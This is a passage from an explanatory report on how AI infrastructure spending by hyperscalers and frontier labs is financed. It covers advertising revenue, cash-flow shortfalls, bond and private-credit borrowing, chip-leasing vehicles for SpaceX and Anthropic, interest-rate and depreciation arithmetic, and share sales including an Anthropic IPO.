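| 2001 | −6.5% (US) | −12% | Google: from $19 million to $86 million |
| 2009 | −12% (US) | −3% | Google: +9% |
| 2020 | −2.5% (world) | +12% | Google advertising: +9%; Facebook: +22% |
| 2022 | +6.6% (world) | +11% | Google advertising: +7%; Meta: −1% |

Internet advertising fell faster than other advertising in 2001 because many of its buyers were internet start-ups, which ran out of money when the dot-com bubble burst. By 2009, its buyers were more varied. Businesses under pressure moved money from newspapers and magazines to search engines, where they paid only for clicks and could see which ones led to sales. Google's advertising revenue fell by 8 per cent in the second quarter of 2020 but recovered within months as shopping moved online and governments replaced much of the income households had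 lost.

Meta struggled in 2022 even though there was no deep recession. Apple had made it harder to track iPhone users, which weakened Meta's ad targeting, and advertisers were growing cautious. Alphabet's revenue growth slowed to 6 per cent in the third quarter of that year, and YouTube's advertising revenue fell, according to RTTNews. Meta had planned to invest $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023 but spent only $28 billion. It attributed much of the cut to a cheaper data-centre design, so weak advertising was probably only part of the reason.

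Digital companies grew through some of these downturns by taking business from other media, and they now have far less left to take. If total advertising falls by 10 per cent, digital companies with 15 per cent of the market can keep their revenue steady as long as other media lose about 12 per cent. If digital companies have 75 per cent, other media would have to lose 40 per cent. Digital advertising was less than a fifth of the American total in 2009. By 2025 it was about 73 per cent of the world total, according to the advertising group WPP Media. A recession as severe as the one in 2009 would therefore hit Alphabet and Meta much harder than that one did.

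Forecasters did not expect such a fall. In December 2025, WPP Media forecast that worldwide advertising revenue would grow by 7.1 per cent in 2026. The companies' own forecasts are more recent and more optimistic. Meta expects revenue of between $73 billion and $76 billion in the fourth quarter, and Amazon expects its advertising to grow by a percentage in the high teens, according to Financial Express' *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion* (2026). Amazon's advertising growth dropped from 26 per cent in the second quarter to 11 per cent in the third, but its Prime Day sale had moved from the third quarter to the second in most large countries. Growth over the two quarters together was about 18 per cent.

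### When cash stopped covering investment

Even with advertising growing, operating cash flow has not kept up with capital expenditure. Epoch AI found that operating cash flow at the five hyperscalers grew by about 23 per cent a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, a third as fast as capital expenditure. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 for the five combined, in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. Free cash flow turned negative earlier than projected at both companies, in the second quarter of 2026 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2026 at Meta.

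Morgan Stanley expects the gap to persist. In September it forecast that hyperscalers would spend more than $1.2 trillion on capital expenditure in 2027 and bring in about $1 trillion of operating cash flow, leaving them at least $200 billion short, according to Dong Jing (2026), in *AI“资本局”*. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) also forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for the six largest companies combined.

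A later Morgan Stanley estimate adds leased data centres and smaller cloud companies. Zhang Yaqi, in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”*, reports that this raises AI investment in 2027 to $1.58 trillion, including $195 billion of leases. Leases commit a company to years of rent but do not count as capital expenditure in its cash-flow statement, so capital expenditure figures understate what the company has agreed to pay.

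Published figures for a single company can look contradictory because they cover different periods. The table gives the latest figures. Alphabet's figures come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and Microsoft's come from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capital expenditure ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
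|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Third quarter of 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Alphabet | Year to September 2026 | 179.5 | 159.8 | 19.7 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2026 | – | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Oracle | Not stated | – | – | −5.4 |

Oracle's figure comes from GlobalData's list in IT-Online, which does not say what period each figure covers. The same list gives Meta's free cash flow as $13.8 billion, down 55.8 per cent. This figure probably covers nine months. It cannot be for the third quarter alone, because Meta reported an outflow of $2.1 billion for that quarter. The fall also implies about $31 billion a year earlier, roughly three times the $10.6 billion that Meta generated in the third quarter of 2025. GlobalData's figure for Amazon, minus $61.8 billion, probably covers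 nine months too. If so, it leaves out the holiday quarter, when Amazon takes in a lot of cash.

Some of the changes may be temporary. Alphabet's operating cash flow fell by 13 per cent in the third quarter even though its operating profit rose by 30 per cent. Rijo attributes the fall partly to growth in inventory, which rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Alphabet did not explain the increase, but it has begun to sell its own AI chips as complete systems. If the inventory consists of chips awaiting sale, much of that cash should return.

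Microsoft's surplus may look better than it is. The company had expected to invest $50 billion in the quarter but spent less because suppliers delivered some capacity late. Morgan Stanley's analysts also point out that Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, an accounting change that moved many leases into a category it leaves out of capital expenditure. This raises reported free cash flow, though Microsoft still owes the rent.

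### What a fall in advertising would remove

A 10 per cent fall in advertising revenue would be severe, but the American total fell by more in 2009. The calculation below multiplies third-quarter advertising revenue by four and holds costs fixed, so each dollar of lost revenue is a dollar of lost cash. The last column compares the loss with the midpoint of each company's spending plan for 2026.

| Company | Yearly advertising revenue ($bn) | Cash lost in a 10% fall ($bn) | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 ($bn) | Loss as share of plan |
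|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 328 | 33 | 200 | 16% |
| Meta | 252 | 25 | 140 | 18% |
| Amazon | 79 | 8 | 220 | 4% |
| Microsoft | 26 | 3 | 175 | 2% |
| Total | 685 | 69 | 735 | 9% |

If the companies raised no extra money and drew nothing from reserves, capital expenditure would fall by $69 billion, or 9 per cent. Profits would fall by a larger percentage. Alphabet would lose about a fifth of its operating profit, and Meta would lose over a quarter of its own, measured before a large legal charge. Lower tax bills would reduce the cash lost to somewhat under $60 billion. Alphabet would also pay less to the websites and phone makers that share its advertising revenue.

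The damage to growth would be larger than the $69 billion loss, however, because companies plan on rising revenue. If they had expected advertising to grow by 15 per cent in 2027, roughly its recent pace, and it fell by 10 per cent instead, they would be about $171 billion short. The four companies may spend about $1 trillion that year, 36 per cent more than in 2026. If they cut that spending by the full shortfall, it would rise by only 13 per cent. An advertising recession on the scale of 2009 could therefore end the exponential growth without making investment fall.

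The companies would probably try to borrow before cutting investment. Meta held $82.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover its loss in the table for about three years. Contracts also make sudden cuts difficult. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for items such as chips, servers, electricity and video rights.

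### How automation could change advertising

In an ordinary recession, advertising recovers as employers rehire. Mass automation could reduce advertising revenue for longer if displaced workers never regained their earnings. The size of the loss would depend on which workers lost their jobs, because advertisers pay most to reach people who spend most. In the fourth quarter of 2023, the last for which Meta published revenue per Facebook user by region, it earned about $68 from each user in the United States and Canada and less than $6 from each user in Asia. If AI displaced well-paid office workers first, advertising revenue could fall by a larger percentage than employment. Even if the lost income went to the owners of AI companies, a few rich households would be unlikely to buy as many shoes, phones and holidays as the workers did.

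AI agents could reduce advertising revenue even if nobody became poorer. People who search for running shoes see advertisements beside the results, but they may see none if an agent compares prices and reviews and places the order for them. Newsio's *The fuel for the AI boom driving the markets is advertising*, a 2025 opinion article, argues that Google, Amazon and Meta are investing partly to protect their advertising businesses from this kind of change.

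The household in this case still spends its $100, and the $10 that the shop used to spend on advertising can go elsewhere. The shop might keep it, cut its price, or pay a commission to the company that runs the agent. If that company were OpenAI, advertising money that now reaches AI through Alphabet would go directly to an AI company. This could seriously threaten Alphabet but might reduce total AI investment only slightly. The money would leave the industry only if the shop kept it or cut its price.

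The effect on Google so far is ambiguous. Search queries grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 than at any time in the previous five years, according to TheWrap. Yet paid clicks rose by only 8 per cent that quarter. They rose by 11 per cent over the first nine months, which implies growth of 12 or 13 per cent in the first half. The slowdown may have occurred because AI-written answers satisfy more people before they reach an advertisement, but paid clicks also cover Gmail, Maps and Google's app shop, so it may have begun outside search.

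A stronger sign of trouble is that Google showed 14 per cent fewer advertisements on other companies' websites and apps than a year earlier. Rijo notes that the business serving websites shrank while the one serving apps grew. One would expect this if people were reading AI answers instead of visiting the sites those answers draw on. But the average price per advertisement rose by 14 per cent, which offset most of the loss.

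Shopping agents are still too new to explain much of this. Meta's agent, Muse, had 2.5 million daily users about six weeks after launch, and shopping was its most popular use, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Meta (Q3 Results)*. Meta's apps have 3.64 billion daily users. But Muse's early adopters are among Meta's most valuable users, so advertising revenue could suffer before most people have an agent.

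For now, AI is probably adding more to advertising revenue than it takes away. Meta's revenue rose by 26 per cent in the third quarter, while its daily users rose by only 3 per cent. The company showed each person about 7 per cent more advertisements and charged 14 per cent more for each one. Meta says AI has improved its recommendations, which keeps people on its apps for longer, and has helped it match advertisements to people. Meta has an interest in saying so, and strong demand from advertisers could also have raised prices. But prices rose even as Meta showed more advertisements, which suggests that advertisers found them more effective.

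Better targeting can offset some loss of income. In the shoe shop example, poorer customers reduced the value of a click from $1 to 80 cents. An AI system that made each click 25 per cent more likely to lead to a sale would bring the value back to $1. But much of that gain comes from taking customers from other shops. If every shop used the same tools while households cut their spending, the shops would compete for fewer sales, and none could keep paying more for advertising than it earned from those sales.

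Automation also reduces the hyperscalers' own costs, though the savings are small relative to their investment. Meta had about 11,800 fewer employees in September 2026 than a year earlier, a fall of 15 per cent. If each had cost $500,000 a year, the annual saving would be about $6 billion, compared with planned capital expenditure of at least $135 billion.

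## Money from banks, bonds and private lenders

Borrowing is usually the cheapest way for a hyperscaler to pay for investment that its operating cash flow does not cover. Bank of America puts the after-tax cost of new debt at about 5 per cent a year and the cost of money from shareholders at more than 11 per cent, according to Xu Chao's *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”* (2026). Lenders accept a lower return than shareholders because the company must pay them first.

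### From household savings to chips

Investment banks arrange most of this borrowing but keep little of the debt. When a company sells a bond, its banks set the price, find the buyers and collect a fee. For example, Morgan Stanley designed the financing of Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana. But the fund manager Pimco bought $18 billion of the $27 billion in bonds, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*. Pimco invests on behalf of pension funds, insurers and individual savers.

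Retirement savings can also reach AI through an insurer. Apollo, an investment firm that has led several of the largest AI deals, owns the insurer Athene, which sells retirement products (Apollo, 2026). Apollo can lend the money that workers put into these products to a company that buys chips, and the interest helps pay the workers' pensions. Banks make some loans themselves, largely with depositors' money. More than 30 banks took part in one loan for a project involving OpenAI and Oracle.

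Investors can buy new bonds partly with the money they get back from old ones, which reduces the need for new savings. In November 2025, JPMorgan expected American companies to sell $1.81 trillion of investment-grade bonds (those with a low risk of default) in 2026. Slightly more than $1 trillion of older bonds would mature, so investors would have to find $802 billion of new money, according to Минфин's *ИИ-бум приведет к рекордному размещению облигаций в 2026 году* (2025). JPMorgan has since raised its sales forecast to about $2 trillion, which would require roughly $1 trillion of new money.

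If many people lost their jobs to automation, they would stop paying into pensions and might start drawing on their savings. Their pension funds and insurers would then buy fewer new bonds, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest unless the people who gained from automation saved more. This would threaten future construction and the refinancing of maturing loans long before it affected data centres that already have long-term funding, because borrowers keep the money from a bond until it matures.

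### How much AI companies borrow

JPMorgan expects companies worldwide to sell $368 billion of investment-grade bonds for AI in 2026 and $450 billion in 2027, Bloomberg reports. The bank also expects $65 billion in 2027 from riskier borrowers' loans and bonds, and $25 billion to $35 billion from securitised debt, which pools rents or loan payments and passes them on to bondholders.

UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* reports forecasts from two other banks, which count different kinds of borrowing. Goldman Sachs counts hyperscalers' own debt and expects a further $300 billion of borrowing for individual projects in 2027. Bank of America includes private loans.

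| What the total includes | 2026 ($bn) | 2027, forecast ($bn) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds for AI, worldwide | 368 | 450 | JPMorgan, in Bloomberg |
| Hyperscalers' own debt | 296 by early November | 440 | Goldman Sachs, in UA.News |
| Public and private AI debt | about 523 | 685 | Bank of America, in UA.News |
| AI debt in dollars, all kinds | 568 by September | – | Xu Chao |

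Bank of America forecasts a 31 per cent rise in 2027 and a fall to $531 billion in 2028. Its 2026 figure, calculated from the 2027 forecast, is lower than the total Xu Chao gives for only part of 2026, so the two figures must cover different borrowing.

JPMorgan forecasts that bond sales will grow by 22 per cent in 2027, while AI spending will nearly double. Its strategists think debt markets are approaching their limits at this scale and that hyperscalers will have to supply more of the money themselves. Lenders can therefore finance a very large investment programme, but probably not one that keeps doubling.

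Bank of America estimates that eight companies will need between $1.2 trillion and $1.5 trillion of outside financing by 2030. The eight are the five hyperscalers, SpaceX, and the AI chip rental companies CoreWeave and Nebius. From 2026 to 2028, they would generate $3.3 trillion of operating cash flow and invest $3.7 trillion. By 2030, those totals would reach $6.6 trillion and $6.9 trillion. Dividends, share buybacks and acquisitions would raise the shortfall to $800 billion.

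In this forecast, companies borrow until their earnings rise. They would need operating cash flow of $1.65 trillion a year in 2029 and 2030, 50% more than their average for the previous three years. If it stayed at that earlier average, the shortfall would grow by $1.1 trillion. S&P Global Ratings similarly assumes that AI revenue will accelerate in 2028 and free cash flow will recover in 2029. J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects companies to depend much more on lenders. It thinks cash flow and share sales will cover only about a quarter of the $5.5 trillion that hyperscalers invest in AI by 2030, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, an article on the German site Aktiencheck.

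### Promises that are not yet debt

In November 2026, Moody's reported that the five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of adjusted debt in mid-2026. They had a further $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of them not counted in that figure, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). About $1 trillion of the commitments were data-centre leases that had not yet begun.

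Morgan Stanley's total of $3.1 trillion also covers Nvidia and Broadcom, which design AI chips. Dong Jing reports that it includes $1.1 trillion of future lease payments and $1.7 trillion of promised purchases. Microsoft had $329 billion of the leases, Meta had $279 billion, and Oracle, by far the smallest of the five hyperscalers, had $261 billion. Xu Chao reports that the total had grown by $1.3 trillion in three months.

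Counting these promises as debt would overstate what the companies owe today, since they will receive buildings, chips and electricity in return. But the payments are largely fixed, whatever the companies earn from AI. If demand for compute fell, a hyperscaler might owe rent on a data centre it could not fill. The promises also help other companies borrow. A developer with a signed lease from Microsoft can show lenders how it will repay them, even before the building exists.

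### Bonds and private credit

A corporate bond pays fixed interest (the coupon) and returns the original sum on a set date. Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds are unsecured, so investors have no claim on a particular data centre and rely on the company's whole business. If an AI project fails, Amazon can still repay them with earnings from its retail business and other cloud services. On December 1, 2026, an Amazon bond due in 2031 yielded 5.47 per cent, only about 0.6 percentage points more than US government debt. This difference, the credit spread, mainly compensates investors for the risk of default.

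Even safe borrowers can sell more bonds than their usual buyers want. Funds and insurers commonly limit how much they lend to one company or industry, and by early September hyperscalers accounted for 19 per cent of investment-grade bond sales by non-financial companies. Hyperscalers have looked for buyers elsewhere, with Alphabet selling a 100-year bond and Amazon its first bond in sterling, according to The Business Times' *The perverse effects of the AI investment boom* (2026).

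Private credit draws on some of the same savings, but the lender negotiates directly with the borrower and usually keeps the loan. The lender can fit the terms to an unusual project and charges more for doing so, partly because the loan would be hard to sell quickly. Private and other directly negotiated loans for AI in 2026 had reached $256 billion by September, almost as much as the $259 billion of investment-grade bonds in the same count.

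### How a special-purpose vehicle works

A special-purpose vehicle named Beignet Investor owns Hyperion. The investment firm Blue Owl put in about $3 billion for 80 per cent of the vehicle, and Meta kept the other 20 per cent. The vehicle sold the $27 billion of bonds, which mature in 2049, and is using the money to build the data centre. Meta will pay rent to the vehicle, which will use it to pay bondholders first and then Blue Owl.

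Meta can end its lease every four years, which keeps the full rent off its balance sheet. If it left, the vehicle would sell the data centre. In return for the right to leave, Meta promised to pay the difference if the sale price is too low to repay the bondholders and return Blue Owl's investment with a modest profit. Meta therefore bears most of the risk, even though the vehicle owes the debt.

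The arrangement is expensive. Beignet's bonds pay 6.58 per cent, while a comparable Meta bond yielded 5.5 per cent. On $27 billion, the difference comes to about $290 million in the first full year.

Oracle uses a more direct guarantee in Michigan, where a financing vehicle planned to sell $14 billion of notes to build a data centre. Oracle's cloud subsidiary has leased the whole site, and the parent company guarantees the leases. The rating agency KBRA (2026) gave the notes a preliminary rating of BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. Moody's rated Oracle itself at the equivalent level.

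### Who pays if SpaceX stops renting its chips

SpaceX owns the former xAI data centres in Memphis and rents computing power to other AI companies. In November 2026, Apollo and Goldman Sachs arranged about $44 billion of debt to supply SpaceX with Nvidia's next generation of chips, according to CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). BlackRock, Goldman's fund-management arm and accounts advised by KKR made the main early commitments.

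A vehicle linked to Apollo will buy the chips for about $47.3 billion and lease them to SpaceX for a little over five years. Aktiencheck's *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026) gives each rent payment as 5 per cent of the financed cost plus interest on the remaining balance. The payments are presumably quarterly, because twenty would then repay the debt in five years. At an interest rate of 8.26 per cent, SpaceX would pay about $7.06 in the first quarter for every $100 financed, of which $5 would reduce the debt.

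If the chips lose value but SpaceX keeps paying the agreed rent, the lenders still receive everything they are due. SpaceX bears the cost, because the machines earn less than it had hoped.

Lenders lose money only if SpaceX defaults and the chips sell for less than the remaining debt. If it stopped paying after two years, eight payments would have reduced the $44 billion debt to $26.4 billion, and the chips would have to sell for 56 per cent of their original price to cover the rest. If they sold for 40 per cent, lenders would be $7.5 billion short. The vehicle's owners would lose their stake first, followed by holders of the subordinated notes and then the senior ones. All could pursue SpaceX for the unpaid rent, but they might have to compete with its other creditors.

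The largest block of notes, $25.2 billion, pays 8.259 per cent interest, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*. That was about 2.3 percentage points more than the average investment-grade bond, even though Moody's rated the notes A3, comfortably inside investment grade. Investors evidently wanted extra interest for a new kind of debt that depends on a single tenant.

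SpaceX used the vehicle to keep the debt off its own books and protect its credit rating. But after an earlier deal for xAI's chips, auditors rejected the accounting, so SpaceX had to record about $13 billion of that deal's debt as its own, according to Mint's *SpaceX’s $40 billion AI debt plan faces market turmoil*.

### What Broadcom's guarantee covers

In June, Broadcom (2026) announced a $35 billion financing for more than a gigawatt of computing capacity that Anthropic would use. Anthropic had no public credit rating at the time. Apollo led the deal with Blackstone. As in SpaceX's case, a financing vehicle buys chips and leases them to the user, but here the chipmaker also protects most of the lenders.

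Broadcom guaranteed $31 billion of senior notes. If Anthropic defaults and the sale of the chips does not raise enough to repay those notes, Broadcom must make up the difference. The second-lien notes, which are repaid only after the senior notes, are not guaranteed.

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle still owed $20 billion on the senior notes and $4 billion on the second-lien notes. If the chips sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would pay the remaining $8 billion owed to the senior holders, and the second-lien holders would get nothing from the sale. If the chips sold for $22 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the second-lien holders would recover half their money.

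The guaranteed notes pay 5.75 per cent and the second-lien notes 8.5 per cent. On $31 billion, that difference would be worth about $850 million a year, but this figure overstates the value of the guarantee because the second-lien holders also rank lower for repayment. Even so, Broadcom's credit lets a young company finance chips at close to the borrowing costs of an established one.

In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone committed to a second vehicle for Anthropic, this one worth $63 billion. Broadcom again supports an amount equal to the senior part of the debt, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Bank of America calculates that if such financing expanded to 20 gigawatts, Broadcom's guarantees would peak at about $370 billion in mid-2029.

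This kind of guarantee is weakest when lenders need it most. AI labs would be most likely to default if demand for compute collapsed, which would also reduce the resale value of chips and Broadcom's own sales. Broadcom could then have to pay out on all its guarantees at once.

Nvidia also supports its customers by promising some smaller cloud companies a minimum income for six years, so their lenders can rely on at least that much. It has agreed with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, on a plan to lend its customers $500 billion. Their joint release, quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments*, refers only to memorandums of understanding, so the sum is a target, not committed money.

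### What a higher interest rate does to a data centre

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to buy AI chips and repays it in equal yearly instalments over five years. It also spends $100 million a year on electricity, staff and other running costs. For a loan of P at an interest rate r over n years, the yearly payment is

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The first two rates below are close to those on Broadcom's guaranteed notes and SpaceX's largest notes. The third is close to the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bond.

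| Interest rate | Yearly loan payment ($m) | Revenue needed each year ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75% | 236 | 336 |
| 8.25% | 252 | 352 |
| 16% | 305 | 405 |

The company needs 5 per cent more revenue if it borrows at 8.25 per cent interest than if it borrows at 5.75 per cent. At 16 per cent it needs 21 per cent more, which would be hard to get if a rival with cheaper loans offered customers the same chips.

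The useful life of the chips affects the annual payment more than a moderate rise in the interest rate does. If the chips earned money for only four years, the company would need to pay $287 million a year even at 5.75 per cent. Over five years, the payment would be that large only if the rate exceeded 13 per cent.

Interest rates affect the cost of buildings more than the cost of chips because companies repay building loans over a longer period. The yearly payment on a $1 billion building loan over 20 years is $85 million at 5.75 per cent interest, $104 million at 8.25 per cent and $169 million at 16 per cent. High rates could therefore delay new sites even if companies could still afford chips for existing ones.

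### When lenders pull back

In July 2026, credit spreads on AI debt widened so sharply that some companies postponed bond sales. Xu Chao reports that Bank of America's analysts see this as a preview of how the market limits itself. When debt becomes too expensive, companies cut investment or instead sell shares or convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares.

Credit tightened again in the autumn. In September, investors bought more than $9 billion a week of default insurance on bonds linked to seven large technology companies, up from $2 billion a week in July. In October, Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, said that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies with little revenue outside AI data centres, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* (2026). Musk competes with these companies and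 was exaggerating, but their borrowing costs had risen steeply.

CoreWeave is the clearest example. In April, CoreWeave (2026) sold $1.75 billion of unsecured bonds at face value, with a coupon of 9.75 per cent. By December 1, the price had fallen to $78.98 per $100 of face value. A buyer at that price would earn 12.3 per cent a year from the coupon and gain $21.02 when the bond matured in October 2031. The combined yield was 16.17 per cent, about 11.3 percentage points more than on government debt.

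That spread implies a yearly default risk of roughly 19 per cent, assuming bondholders would recover 40 per cent of their money after a default. A 19 per cent chance of losing the other 60 per cent is an expected loss of about 11.3 per cent a year, which would use up the whole spread. The true risk is probably lower, because investors also want extra return for bearing uncertainty.

CoreWeave pays 9.75 per cent on the bonds it has already sold, but the 16 per cent yield indicates what similar new borrowing might cost. The company could afford little extra interest. It expected net interest of between $860 million and $940 million in the third quarter, about four times its adjusted operating profit, according to Aktiencheck's *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026).

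But even CoreWeave can still borrow. On December 3, the company reduced the cost of a $4.3 billion loan after investors offered more than $10 billion. Strong demand also increased the size of SpaceX's deal, and five AI bond issues raised $67 billion between October 29 and early November. So far, the squeezes have raised borrowing costs and delayed some borrowers without stopping lending for long.

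However, lenders have favoured companies with businesses outside AI. Morgan Stanley's analysts think Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft can withstand higher borrowing costs, while weaker companies face growing difficulty. The best terms go to companies that could repay from advertising, software or retail, which supports the argument's second premise more strongly than the borrowing totals do. A deep fall in advertising would therefore reduce Alphabet's and Meta's cash and also make lenders less willing to replace it.

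### Loans that end too soon and chips that age too fast

Many borrowers plan to repay one loan by taking out another. A developer might use a short bank loan during construction and replace it with longer debt once a tenant is paying rent. Moody's expects more American data centres to refinance through private credit and securitised debt, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody's says* (2026). The plan fails if lenders have lost confidence by the time the first loan is due, even if the tenant is still paying rent.

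Moody's warned that many private loans will fall due between 2027 and 2029, according to Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*. About 17 per cent of the 607 borrowers it tracked had used an option to add interest to their debt instead of paying it in cash. If CoreWeave had to refinance $10 billion of 9.75 per cent debt at 16 per cent, its yearly interest bill would rise by $625 million. That is about $156 million a quarter, or two thirds of the operating profit it expected in the third quarter.

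Another problem is that chips can lose resale value faster than the borrower repays the loan. The example below assumes a loan repaid evenly over six years and chips that lose 35 per cent of their remaining value each year.

| Years after purchase | Loan left, per $100 borrowed | Value of chips that cost $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $83 | $65 |
| 2 | $67 | $42 |
| 3 | $50 | $27 |
| 4 | $33 | $18 |
| 5 | $17 | $12 |

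A default in the second or third year would leave lenders $23 to $24 short for every $100 they had lent. SpaceX's five-year repayment schedule reduces this shortfall, and Broadcom's guarantee means Broadcom would cover most of it.

Nobody knows how fast the newest chips will lose value. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that software updates extend their useful lives, though he has a financial interest in selling chips. Anthropic's agreement to rent Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, also suggests that older chips still earn money while compute is scarce. But a slump that caused many borrowers to default would also end that scarcity.

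### Whether AI borrowing crowds out other borrowers

Crowding out happens when one group borrows so much that others must pay more to borrow or go without. A professor at Sciences Po argues in The Business Times that hyperscalers selling long-term bonds compete with governments for money from pension funds and insurers, and that these rich companies may outbid the poorest countries. Developing countries are already under pressure, having paid $741 billion more on their foreign debts between 2022 and 2024 than they received in new loans.

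JPMorgan expects technology and media companies to sell $612 billion of American investment-grade bonds in 2027, about 30 per cent of the total, according to SBS's *내년 AI발 미 회사채 발행 2천800조 원…사상 최대*. But it expects borrowing for mergers to fall by 52 per cent, which would leave room for AI borrowing without a large rise in total bond sales. In another report, described in Mint's *AI's trillion-dollar infrastructure bet* (2026), the bank says that competition for capital is increasing but markets are becoming better prepared for the extra debt.

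Credit spreads are a partial test of whether AI borrowers are taking money from other companies. If they were, those companies' spreads should be unusually wide, but the average American investment-grade bond yields less than one percentage point more than government debt, below the 15-year average of about 1.25 points. The strain is visible mainly among AI companies. Over three months, Oracle's spread widened by 1.78 points, while those of four larger cloud companies widened by only 0.15 points.

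Spreads would not show a rise in interest rates for all borrowers, including governments. AI borrowing may have contributed to such a rise, but so have large government deficits and the Federal Reserve's rate increase in September 2026. The evidence for crowding out is therefore weak for companies and unclear for governments and poor countries.

Defenders of the spending argue that strong companies can handle the debt. In July, Moody's judged that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta still had some of the strongest balance sheets in the world and were unlikely to lose their investment-grade ratings soon, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Moodys says unprecedented AI spending threatens credit quality of Amazon, Meta, Alphabet* (2026). In its November report, Moody's still found that most hyperscalers could take on more debt.

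That is a good reason not to fear that hyperscalers will default, but it does not address the complaint about crowding out. A borrower that can comfortably pay 6 per cent is more likely to outbid a poor country than one that cannot. The hyperscalers' strength also does little for weaker companies further down the chain. Moody's expects banks, private credit funds and other investors to bear more of the risk. According to ot.gr, Moody's also thinks a loss of confidence would hit smaller cloud companies and AI developers hardest.

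## Money from shareholders and oil states

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money. The buyers become part-owners and profit only if the company does well. This suits frontier labs, whose lenders often want a chipmaker to guarantee the loan, but how much a lab can raise depends on what investors think it is worth.

Suppose investors value a lab at V just before a sale (its pre-money valuation) and put in M. They then own a stake of

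s = M / (V + M)

so selling a stake of s raises

M = V × s / (1 − s)

A lab valued at $900 billion before the investment can raise $100 billion by selling a 10 per cent stake. At half that valuation, the same stake would raise $50 billion, and the lab would have to sell about 18 per cent to raise $100 billion.

### What the labs have raised

The table lists some of the labs' recent share sales. The 2025 figures come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The March and May 2026 figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (its headline is in Singapore dollars) and MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. OpenAI's latest figures come from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд*.

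| Date | Lab | New money ($bn) | Valuation including the new money ($bn) | Stake sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | 3.5 | 61.5 | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | 13 | 183 | 7.1% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | 122 | 852 | 14.3% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 65 | 965 | 6.7% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | 105 | about 1,500 | about 7% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | 15 | about 1,265 | 1.2% |

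Anthropic raised 30 times as much money in November 2026 as in March 2025, almost entirely because its valuation had risen. It sold roughly 6 or 7 per cent of itself each time.

The November sale was Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. Anthropic filed confidentially in June, saying the offering would depend on market conditions, and made its plans public in October. Investors then thought the company might be worth $2 trillion. After technology shares fell in early November, some considered a valuation of only $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Demand recovered, and the shares sold for $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

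Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion that buyers paid in its IPO. The rest went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. At a valuation of $1.1 trillion, the same new shares would have raised only about $58 billion. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to other companies. Together, the two sales cover about 12 per cent of the nearly $900 billion that it has agreed to spend on compute (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The remainder will have to come from customers, lenders or further share sales.

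The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, but Anthropic gained nothing directly from the rise, because buyers on the stock exchange pay other shareholders. The price will matter when the company next needs money. In a study of 32 of the largest IPOs, the shares of more than half the companies fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in the first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). A 50 per cent fall would leave Anthropic with its $105 billion but halve what it could raise by selling another 7 per cent.

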